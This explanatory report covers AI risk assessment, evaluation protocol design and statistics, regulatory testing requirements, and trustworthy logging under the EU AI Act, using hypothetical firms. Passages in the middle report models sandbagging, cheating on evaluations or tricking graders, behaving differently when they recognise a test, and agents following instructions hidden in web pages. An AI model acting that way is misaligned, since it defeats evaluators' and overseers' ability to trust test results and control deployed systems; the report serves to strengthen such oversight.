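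A risk estimate of "0.3 percent a year" would look more scientific than "low", but if it came from a few experts' guesses, it would mostly give those guesses false authority. When a qualitative judgement comes with a written argument, critics can dispute individual steps, which they cannot do with a number alone. Mowshowitz, for example, could accept that pervasive misalignment would probably have been discovered by now while rejecting the claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient.

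The objection is that a standard stated in words is too easy to satisfy. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, they can endorse the same sentence even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100. A developer that wants to release a model also writes the argument, chooses the wording and decides when the case is strong enough. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, warning that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reached different conclusions from Anthropic on similar evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found the case in the February report inadequate. After the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but considered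 it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

The objection is strong, but the data are still missing, so developers will have to rely on judgement for these risks. They can make that judgement easier to check by attaching a rough range of probabilities to each risk term they use and admitting that the range is a guess. The Code also requires them to state when the justification would no longer hold, and they can answer with specific conditions. Larkfield, for instance, could write that its rating of "low" for biological weapons assumes that fewer than 30 percent of novices complete the stand-in task, and that its filters run on every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors. An outsider can check both conditions without agreeing on what "low" means.

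## Designing evaluations that can support a release decision

The share of novices who complete Larkfield's stand-in laboratory task depends heavily on how Larkfield runs the test. Novices who get one afternoon with the public chatbot will probably do worse than novices who get a week, a web search tool and a model without filters. A company should settle these details, like its risk limit, before it sees any results. Careful evaluators set them out in a protocol that covers the whole procedure, from the choice of tasks to the scoring.

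### What to settle before the first run

Larkfield's protocol for the laboratory task could look like this:

| To settle | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the model's help, fewer than 30 percent of people with an undergraduate degree in biology complete the task |
| Model version and configuration | The exact version due for release, at its highest reasoning setting, with the filters off |
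| Prompts and tools | Participants write their own prompts after a two-hour lesson; the model can search the web and run code |
| Attempts | One plan from each of 100 participants, who have five working days |
| Scoring rule | Two biologists mark each plan against a checklist, without knowing whether its writer had the model; a third settles disagreements |
| Pass mark | At 30 percent or more, Larkfield strengthens its safeguards before release |
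| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Four engineers spend three weeks improving the instructions and tools, using other tasks |

A hosting company may serve a compressed copy of a model that performs worse than the original. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to record who served the model and to compare early results with published scores. Similarly, if Larkfield updates its model without changing the name, Penhallow's test results will no longer describe the product it uses, so Penhallow should test and run a fixed, dated version.

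The number of attempts can change a result more than the choice of model. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10 percent of single attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@5, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Pass@5 suits cases where an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success. Penhallow's assistant writes one summary per applicant, so its single-attempt rate is the relevant measure.

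Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, using better prompts, more tools, more computing time and sometimes further training. Without it, a low score may only show that the testers didn't know how to use the model. But engineers who keep adjusting prompts on the same questions they later report results for will inflate the score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. A bank of 500 questions might leave 125 for the final run, and a score of 90 percent on those would have an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. The shares are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a large bank can hold back more.

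Elicitation also has no clear stopping point, since testers might always find a better prompt with another week of work. Larkfield can at least decide in advance how much effort to spend and report it, so that readers can judge whether a determined attacker would try harder.

Evaluation plans sometimes change, usually because of a bug. An evaluator who finds a bug should record the change and the reason for it, and report the results from before and after the change. Filing the protocol with someone outside the team before the first run makes it harder to describe an inconvenient result as a bug.

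### What an outsider needs to repeat the test

An average score is of little use to someone trying to repeat a test. The International Network tells evaluators to keep a full record of the model's inputs and outputs, and a separate record of any automated grader's judgments. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the settings for generation and scoring. Each run needs a label stating its purpose, so that an outsider who sees forty runs with only the last marked as final can ask about the other thirty-nine.

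Repeating an evaluation won't reproduce every answer. Even at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word, outputs vary with factors such as how the provider groups requests on its machines. The overall results of the two runs should still agree within the stated uncertainty.

Larkfield can't publish everything on this list, because its test questions about pathogens could help an attacker. An evaluator who repeats its most important tests will therefore have to work under confidentiality, and Larkfield must keep a working copy of the tested version after it stops selling the model.

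### European and American guidance

The Code of Practice requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in the evaluations for a full risk assessment. Samwald and colleagues divide this into three properties. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting, with large enough samples and no test questions in the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

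The Code is more specific about elicitation. A signatory's elicitation must match the skill of the attackers in its own risk scenarios and the tools the model is likely to have in real use. The signatory must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If it relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, it must test that safeguard against people trying to break it.

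Testing teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough time, which under the Code is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and enough budget to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the model's score. A signatory must also appoint qualified outside evaluators unless it can show that it searched for them and found none, or that the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

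These requirements are demanding, but they set no sample sizes or pass marks. The Code mostly asks for "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so officials will often have to argue about whether a particular test was good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the Code's elicitation requirement with what eight developers had disclosed, looking for specific techniques such as extra computing time and pass@5 scoring in weapons-related tests. Such a comparison can identify developers that disclose little, but those developers may still have used the techniques.

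American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST offers it to developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

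Princeton University researchers argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft gave too little weight to reliability. They had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Suppose two assistants each handle 70 percent of applications correctly, so a single run would give them the same score. If one always fails on scanned documents, Penhallow can send those to a person, but it has no such remedy for an assistant that fails unpredictably.

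### China's numerical protocol

China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) includes the numerical requirements that the Code lacks. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued the standard in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, but it supports China's filing process for public-facing services.

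The standard lists 31 types of risk, from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination, trade-secret violations and unreliable medical information. An answer is "qualified" if it contains none of them. The main text requires at least 90 percent of answers to qualify, and a reference appendix sets out how to test this and the model's refusals:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Result needed |
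|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | At least 90 percent qualified in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The provider must update all three question banks at least once a month. The last test is a sensible addition because a model that refused everything would pass the other two. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

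An official can check these criteria without interpreting a phrase like "state of the art". But the 90 percent pass mark applies to the combined score for all the risks. The appendix requires only 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others. Fifty questions are 2.5 percent of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on three of those 17 risks, score about 92.5 percent, and pass. A minimum score for each risk would fix this, although 25 sampled questions per risk would measure performance on each only roughly.

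The pass mark is also the same however harmful the bad answers are. A rate of one in ten may be tolerable for mild regional stereotypes, but it would be far too high for instructions that could kill someone.

### What a 90 percent pass mark proves

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to exactly 90 percent of the questions that users might ask. In random samples of 1,000 it averages 900 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. It will score a little above 900 in some samples and a little below in others, and so it passes about half the time. The binomial distribution gives the chances for other cases:

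| True rate | 100 questions, pass at 90 | 1,000 questions, pass at 900 | 1,000 questions, pass at 916 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 percent | 33 percent | 3 percent | Under 0.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 58 percent | 53 percent | 5 percent |
| 92 percent | 82 percent | 99 percent | 70 percent |

With 1,000 questions, the test separates 88 percent from 92 percent well. With 100, a model at 88 percent passes one time in three.

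The last column shows the effect of requiring stricter proof. If the regulator wants a model at exactly 90 percent to pass no more than one time in twenty, it has to raise the pass mark to 916. A model at 92 percent then fails three times in ten. The right mark depends on whether wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly delaying one. For severe harms the higher mark makes more sense, and a developer that wants fewer good models to fail can pay for more questions.

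Allowing repeated tries makes any pass mark easier to meet by chance. A model at 88 percent that gets ten tries, each with fresh questions, has about a 24 percent chance of passing at least once. The protocol should therefore specify which run counts, and the report should list every run.

Small human studies are much less precise. With 100 participants, Larkfield's result of 33 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 24 to 43 percent, which includes both Larkfield's lower limit of 30 percent and the next tier's threshold of 40 percent. Larkfield would need more than 900 participants to narrow the interval to three points either way. It can't realistically recruit that many for every release, so it has to rely on its safety margin.

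All these figures are calculated as if the questions were a random sample of everything users might ask, which is never quite true of a question bank. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its February 2026 report AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is harder to estimate, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on that population. A provider that samples 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 learns a lot about accuracy on the bank, but much less about accuracy on the public's questions if its staff wrote most of the bank in a week from the same few templates.

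### When nothing goes wrong

Larkfield sends 300 disguised requests for help with pathogens to its filtered model, and the filters stop them all. If each request has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that the filters stop all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1 percent, this chance is 4.9 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, Larkfield can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

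The general bound comes from setting the chance of a clean result at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Larkfield needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, and about 300,000 to support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the upper bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

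Checking 300,000 answers by hand would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. An automated grader is the only practical choice at that scale, but if it wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, people will still have to read the 300 answers it flagged by mistake.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real requests and don't depend on one another. That is roughly true of job applications but not of attacks, because attackers look for whatever works and then share it. A filter that stopped 300 random attempts may still fail every time against a method that wasn't tested. Larkfield should therefore also pay skilled people to search for ways past the filter, as the Code's rule on testing safeguards implies. Such a search can show that a weakness exists, but it can't provide a failure rate, and a search that finds nothing mainly reflects how hard the searchers tried.

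### Leaked questions and shortcuts

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, such as the model's memory of test questions it saw during training. This could happen under the Chinese standard, which suggests that providers use a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then retest it. A provider that uses the same bank for the final test will learn little about how the model handles new questions.

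The best remedy is a set of questions that the developer has never seen. In 2026 NIST started a programme of this kind, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but so far it covers only models that process images and text. Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. The questions can also leak during the test, because they pass through the developer's servers. To prevent this, the Code forbids signatories to store or analyse outside evaluators' test data without permission, but an evaluator can't easily check that they comply.

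Agents, models that use tools over many steps, can also find an answer during the test or trick the scoring program. If nobody notices, the score overstates the model's skill at the intended task. NIST reported that CAISI found several examples of both kinds of cheating in its own past evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

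Evaluators can cut off internet access and read the transcripts, using a second model to flag suspicious passages for people to check. But a test without internet access is less like real use, and a model built to flag known tricks may miss new ones.

### Graders that make mistakes

Suppose a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 88 percent, and the automated grader marks a quarter of the bad answers as acceptable. In a typical sample of 1,000, 30 of the 120 bad answers pass, and the model scores 91 percent. The grader's errors raise the model's chance of passing the Chinese test's automated check from 3 percent to about 88 percent. The separate human check would probably catch the problem, which is a good reason to require both checks.

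The International Network recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. The sample has to be large because bad answers are rare. If people recheck 200 of this model's answers, they will find only about 24 bad ones. If the grader overlooked six of those, its true miss rate could be from about 10 to 47 percent. A second automated grader helps by showing where the two disagree, but it won't reveal mistakes that both make.

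Answer keys contain errors too. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the key for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some agents had confidently solved tasks but were marked wrong, which made them look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved. Anyone using a test to decide a release should check its answer key, starting with the questions where strong models were confident but marked wrong.

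### Tests unlike real use

Penhallow's engineers might test the assistant on 500 tidy English CVs. Real applicants send scanned certificates, photographs of documents, and cover letters in Dutch and Polish. A good score on the tidy set would be weak evidence of how well the assistant handles this material.

Penhallow can draw its test cases from recent applications, with names removed, and run the assistant for a month without showing recruiters the summaries. It can also change small details that shouldn't matter, since the Princeton researchers found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was still a draft in August, proposes a four-stage method for assessments built around a particular use, starting from the organisation's own objectives.

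Past applications can't show how applicants will behave once they know that software reads their CVs. Larkfield has a harder problem. Nobody can safely test a real weapons scenario, so it has to argue that its stand-in task is close enough to one. The Code's definition of external validity suggests documenting where the test environment differs from the real world, which gives critics specific claims to dispute.

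### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The separation was far from perfect, and an internal difference doesn't prove that a model behaves differently.

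An evaluation can overstate or understate a model's safety. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or behave badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The first matters most for a release decision because it can make an unsafe model look safe. Adding questions won't fix this if the model recognises all of them as tests.

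It is uncertain how much models' recognition that they are being tested distorts current results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That was the right decision if the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model's good behaviour reflected its alignment, but it left the developer without an outside opinion.

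In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models adapted their answers to the user's inferred identity, and tended to be more cautious when they inferred that the user worked at an AI company. The average effect was small. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones. An evaluator who finds no such remarks in the transcripts therefore can't conclude that the model hadn't inferred who the user was.

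Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no cues that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right, and Larkfield can partly address both points by building tests from realistic tasks and comparing the results with a privacy-protected sample of ordinary use. The comparison works for common behaviour, such as how often the model invents a source, but it can't show whether the model would do something catastrophic in a situation that has never arisen.

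*A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers with access to a model's internals adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But the researchers had trained that model to behave differently in tests, so they knew what to look for. Larkfield has no such knowledge of its own model. It should treat good behaviour in a test as weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, and avoid any safety argument that depends on that behaviour alone.

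## Deciding what to log and keeping the logs trustworthy

Tests before release can't establish how a system will behave with real users, so an organisation also has to record what the system does after release. The law largely lets the organisation choose what to record.

### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems, so they don't apply to a chatbot that answers customers' questions about delivery times. They will apply to Penhallow's assistant from December 2027 because it screens job applicants.

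Article 12 concerns design. Its first paragraph, on the page European Commission's *Article 12*, says that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. Under the second paragraph, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which it may undergo a substantial modification (a change that the provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose);
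- post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use;
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system, which Article 26(5) requires.

Only the third paragraph of Article 12 lists specific log contents, and it applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces from a camera feed. Such a system must record at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Penhallow has no such list to follow, and Article 12 does not expressly require it to log the model version or even the text of a summary.

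Article 19(1) requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. Penhallow is both provider and deployer, so both duties apply to it. If it had bought a finished product, the vendor might hold most of the logs. Article 13(3)(f) in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text would then require the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

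Article 12 requires the ability to record, and the other two articles require companies to keep whatever the system has recorded, but none of them states outright that logging must be switched on. A regulator is unlikely to accept this as a defence from a deployer that turned logging off, because without logs the deployer could hardly monitor the system as Article 26(5) requires.

Anyone who turns these articles into criteria should check the paragraph numbers against the official text. *AI system logging*, a proposal for a logging standard from the British standards body BSI, cites a 2022 draft that put the deployer's monitoring duty in Article 29(4). The record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), at one point places the biometric list in "Article III".

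### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to build logging into any AI system. The European standard prEN 18229-1 (the "pr" marks a draft) sets out what a provider has to log for Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one places that specification within EU regulation and maps its own clauses to the Act. A provider will need both because the European draft makes parts of the international standard compulsory. The European draft also relies on a European risk management standard that is still a draft.

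In June 2026 Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was out for comment among national standards bodies. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. Human oversight now has its own part of the European series, which DIN published for comment in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

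In October 2025, Europe's standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). But the forecast publication date for prEN 18229-1 is now 30 May 2027. The European Commission must then review the standard before listing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Penhallow will therefore have at most six months between the listing and the start of its duties, and possibly no time.

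CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. It groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation (such as a user's request or a software error), automated monitoring (a suspected attack or a drift in the model's behaviour) and human oversight (a person stepping in). Under the draft, providers must use their technical documentation to justify the choice of events, the accuracy of the timestamps and any limits on storage.

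*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes the draft's logging component as having no fixed schema, with a sample data structure in an annex. BSI had proposed more, including machine-readable schemas. Without a common format, an auditor has to learn how each provider arranges its records and can't run the same software on all of them. But a single format that suited both an insulin pump and a CV screener would probably have been too general to help much.

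CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* goes further than the Act's wording. It defines traceability under Article 12 to mean that a provider or an authority can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning, and can verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This verification requires knowing which version was running, so a provider that follows the draft has to log versions even though Article 12 never mentions them.

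### Working from risks to events

AESIA's guide, which is not binding and dates from December 2025, offers a practical way to choose events. The company takes the measures from its risk assessment and asks, for each one, whether it needs evidence that a particular event happened. If so, it defines the record's purpose, scope and fields, and names a person responsible for it. For Penhallow, this produces a short list:

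| Measure or risk | Events to log |
|---|---|
| Recruiters must open the original application before rejecting anyone | Every opening of an application and every decision, with the recruiter and the time |
| A check blocks disqualifying statements that have no matching passage in the application | Every statement checked, with the matching passage or the block |
| Summaries may leave out foreign degrees | The degrees found in the application and those that appear in the summary |
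| A change to the model or its instructions may alter the results | Every change of version, and who approved it |

The list will need revising. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European draft requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log. If applicants start hiding instructions in white text, for example, Penhallow will want to log any text that a person reading the page couldn't see.

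AESIA works through an example close to Penhallow's, a system for deciding which employees to promote. Its record contains the time and user of each action, the candidates' profiles, the results of each assessment, the decision with its justification, and any alerts about discriminatory patterns. The record documents people's actions and decisions well but omits the model version, which is in the guide's general list of 19 items a record can contain. That list seems designed for older predictive systems. It includes inputs, outputs and configuration settings, but not system instructions, retrieved documents or calls to other software, all of which can change what a generative system writes.

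### A record for a generative system

The layout below adds those items. The right-hand column is a filled-in record from March 2027, when Penhallow is still trying out the assistant:

| Field | What to record | Penhallow's record |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | One identifier shared by all records of the run | 7730418 |
| Time | Start and end, with the offset from universal time | 2027-03-09, 09:31:07 to 09:31:19, +01:00 |
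| User or agent identity | Who or what started the run, and with which permissions | The assistant's own account, for recruiter R-017; can only read applications |
| Model and configuration | Exact version and settings | Larkfield's model, version of 2 February 2027; temperature 0; assistant release 2.3 |
| System instructions | Full text, or a version number if the company keeps every version | Version 41 |
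| Input | The user's request and any files | Application A-58213 (a CV and a scanned certificate); job description J-112, version 3 |
| Retrieved documents | The passages that the model received, and their edition | Penhallow's table of equivalent driving licences, rows for Poland, January 2027 |
| Tool calls and results | Each call, what the system sent and what came back, including errors | Text extraction: CV read; page 2 of the certificate unreadable |
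| Output | The text the user saw, and any draft that the system discarded | "Meets four of five requirements. No forklift certificate found." |
| Filter decisions | Each filter that ran, its version and its result | Source check 1.4: blocked one sentence about a driving ban, no matching passage |
| Human override | Who disregarded or changed the output, when and why | 10:02, R-017 opened the application, found the forklift certificate on page 2 and invited the applicant |

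If the log held only the input and output, an engineer would see a summary that wrongly reported a missing certificate and would probably blame the model. The tool result shows that the model never received the page. A better scanner might fix this fault, but changing the instructions would not.

The recruiter acted half an hour after the assistant finished, so the logging system should write her decision in a second record with the same run number. Adding it to the first record would require the system to allow changes to old records, and anyone who wanted to hide something could use the same permission. The table shows the two records together for ease of reading. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires logging functions to support links between records where managing the risk depends on them.

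According to VDE, the draft calls for records of failures to include details of the failed operation, any retries and any fallback. If Larkfield's service were overloaded and Penhallow's software sent the application to a smaller model instead, a record showing only the model Penhallow normally uses would be false.

Larkfield may also apply its own instructions and filters that Penhallow can't see, so Penhallow should ask Larkfield to include a request number, the exact model version and the outcome of any filter with each answer. The two companies can then match their logs if something goes wrong.

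### Why agents need a record of every step

Penhallow might later let the assistant look up certificates in online registers and email applicants about missing documents. For one application, the input would be an instruction to check it, and the output would be a message that the assistant had checked it and emailed the applicant. Neither would show whether the assistant had emailed the wrong person or attached somebody else's CV.

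The closing message is also only the agent's account of its own work. The mail server's record of the recipient and attachments is better evidence, so the company should log each action at the tool that performs it rather than rely on the agent's description. It should also keep a copy of whatever the agent read. If the agent followed an instruction hidden on a web page and the page's owner later removed it, nobody could explain the agent's behaviour without that copy.

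It is also harder to identify who took an action when several agents are involved. An agent may hand part of a task to a second agent, which calls a third. If they all use the same account, the log won't show which agent took each action. The log entry for each call needs to identify the agent that made it, the agent that delegated the work, and the person on whose authority they acted.

Logs of an agent's run can become very large if they record the model's full input at every step, because the agent's software typically sends the model the whole history of the run each time. If each of 40 steps adds 5 kilobytes, logging the full input every time takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 kilobytes, whereas logging only the new material takes 200. Many agents also replace the older part of a long history with a summary. The log must include that summary, because from then on it is the only information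 the model receives about those earlier steps.

Even large logs are affordable. Say Larkfield's internal agents carry out 10,000 runs a day and each run produces 2 megabytes of records. Over six months, Larkfield has to store:

10,000 × 2 MB × 183 days = 3,660,000 MB, or about 3.7 terabytes

One ordinary hard drive can hold that, although Larkfield should keep at least two copies. If the agents work through screenshots and each run takes 50 megabytes, the total is about 92 terabytes, which a company with $2 billion in revenue can still afford to store. Reading the logs would cost more than storing them. At five minutes a run, reading one day's records would take 833 hours, a full day's work for more than a hundred people.

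### Making tampering visible

Article 12 doesn't mention tampering. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires an organisation to identify what is needed to protect the integrity of its logs. One common technique is a hash chain.

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives it too. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also covers the fingerprint before it:

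hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Someone at Penhallow might want to hide the fact that a recruiter rejected an applicant without opening the application. He edits the second of the three records below so that the recruiter appears to have opened it. (Real fingerprints are much longer than these invented ones.)

| Record | Fingerprint stored at the time | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
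| 1. Summary for A-58213 | 4b9e | 4b9e |
| 2. Rejection of A-58213 | c07a | 19d3 |
| 3. Summary for A-58214 | 83f1 | e6b8 |

An examiner who recomputes the chain sees a mismatch from the second record onwards. She would also notice if someone had removed a record from the middle, inserted one or reordered the records.

But an insider who controls the whole log can also recompute every later fingerprint, so the altered chain will look intact. Penhallow therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as its accountants. Once they hold 83f1, nobody can change the first three records without the examiner noticing when she compares the two copies. If Penhallow sends a fingerprint every hour, an insider can still rewrite or delete anything logged since the last one, which is up to about 280 summaries at 200,000 a month.

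A hash chain cannot detect events that never reached the log, because it covers only the records the logging service received. After the afternoon outage of Penhallow's logging service, a chain over the remaining records would still have verified. A hash chain also cannot detect a record that was false when it was logged.

To find missing records, Penhallow needs a count from outside the log. If Larkfield bills it for 200,000 calls in a month and the log contains 199,400, 600 are unaccounted for. Penhallow has to log retries, or they will look like gaps. The European draft supports this approach, since its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. The recruitment system could send a notice of each application before the assistant starts work, and a notice without a summary would then count as an event. Even this wouldn't catch a recruiter who pastes a CV into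 a public chatbot at home, because neither system is involved.

Penhallow must also decide what the assistant does while logging is down. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of log storage. Penhallow can stop producing summaries, because a few hours' delay in hiring does little harm. For an insulin pump, another of AESIA's examples, stopping could be more dangerous than running without a log.

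### Privacy, secrecy and retention

The logs that best explain a decision also contain the most personal data. At 200,000 applications a month, six months of Penhallow's full logs would hold 1.2 million applications and be valuable to a thief.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for their purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. Article 12 of the Act doesn't by itself justify keeping every CV, because it expressly requires logging of input data only for remote biometric systems. Penhallow has to show that it needs the text, for example to check whether the summaries are accurate. The Dutch data protection authority generally advises employers to delete a rejected applicant's data within four weeks of the end of the hiring procedure, or within a year if the applicant agrees. The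 Act's six-month minimum is binding, unlike this guidance, but data protection law takes precedence over the Act, so Penhallow should get legal advice before it chooses a retention period.

By contrast, CEN-CENELEC's European draft on logging would require the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify and attribute the harm, if that harm is irreversible. A rejected applicant may learn only a year later that others with foreign degrees had the same experience. People could dispute whether a lost job counts as irreversible, but for many applicants it will be.

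A single retention period can't satisfy both demands. Penhallow could instead separate the contents of its logs:

| Contents | Kept for | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, filter decisions and fingerprints | Three years | Engineers and auditors |
| Summaries, and the passages they relied on | Six months | Two named compliance officers |
| The key that links application numbers to names | Six months | The data protection officer |
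| The applications themselves, held outside the log | Four weeks after the vacancy closes | Recruiters for that vacancy |

Once Penhallow deletes the applications after four weeks, nobody can check the summaries for omissions. It therefore has to check before then whether the summaries leave out foreign degrees. An auditor who came once a year would find summaries for only half the year. Penhallow could keep the summaries longer, but it would then need a stronger reason under the GDPR.

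Deletion also seems to conflict with the hash chain, because removing a record breaks it. Penhallow can avoid this by storing personal text separately and putting only the text's fingerprint in the chained record. The chain then still verifies after Penhallow deletes the text. However, someone could recover a short text, such as a name, by computing the fingerprints of common names and looking for a match. To prevent this, Penhallow should add a long random number to each text before computing its fingerprint, and delete the number together with the text.

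AESIA advises companies to authorise and document every deletion, and to keep any records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises their destruction. It also suggests recording who reads the logs, when and from where, and with what level of permission. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows outsiders access only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and later delete them.

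Pseudonyms protect applicants only partly. If the log shows "A-58213" instead of a name, an engineer can investigate a fault without immediately learning whose application it was. But a summary that mentions the applicant's last three employers will still identify many people, and under the GDPR the data remain personal as long as someone holds the key linking pseudonyms to names. Tool calls can also contain passwords and access keys, which the logging software should remove before it writes the record. Otherwise, everyone who can read the log will be able to use them.

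Some developers offer business customers a zero-retention contract, under which the developer doesn't store the customer's requests or the model's answers. If Penhallow signs one with Larkfield, Penhallow will have the only copy, so any gap in its log will be permanent. Zero retention also makes it much harder for Larkfield to detect an attacker who splits a dangerous project across five accounts, because it keeps none of the five conversations. A contract could let Larkfield keep only the requests that its filters flag, but Larkfield would then have no record of the ones its filters missed.

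### How logging fails

Missing version information is probably the easiest fault to prevent. If Penhallow's records name Larkfield's model but not its dated version, and complaints about foreign degrees begin in May, nobody can tell from the log whether an update caused the problem. The same difficulty arises if an engineer edits the system instructions without giving the new text a version number.

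Companies sometimes record only a sample of runs to save money. Sampling works for measuring common behaviour, such as average response times, but not for finding rare errors or investigating individual complaints. At a rate of 1 in 100, Penhallow would expect to record 2 of the assistant's 200 invented disqualifying facts in a month, and the chance of recording none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If an applicant complained, there would be a 99 percent chance that Penhallow had no record of her case.

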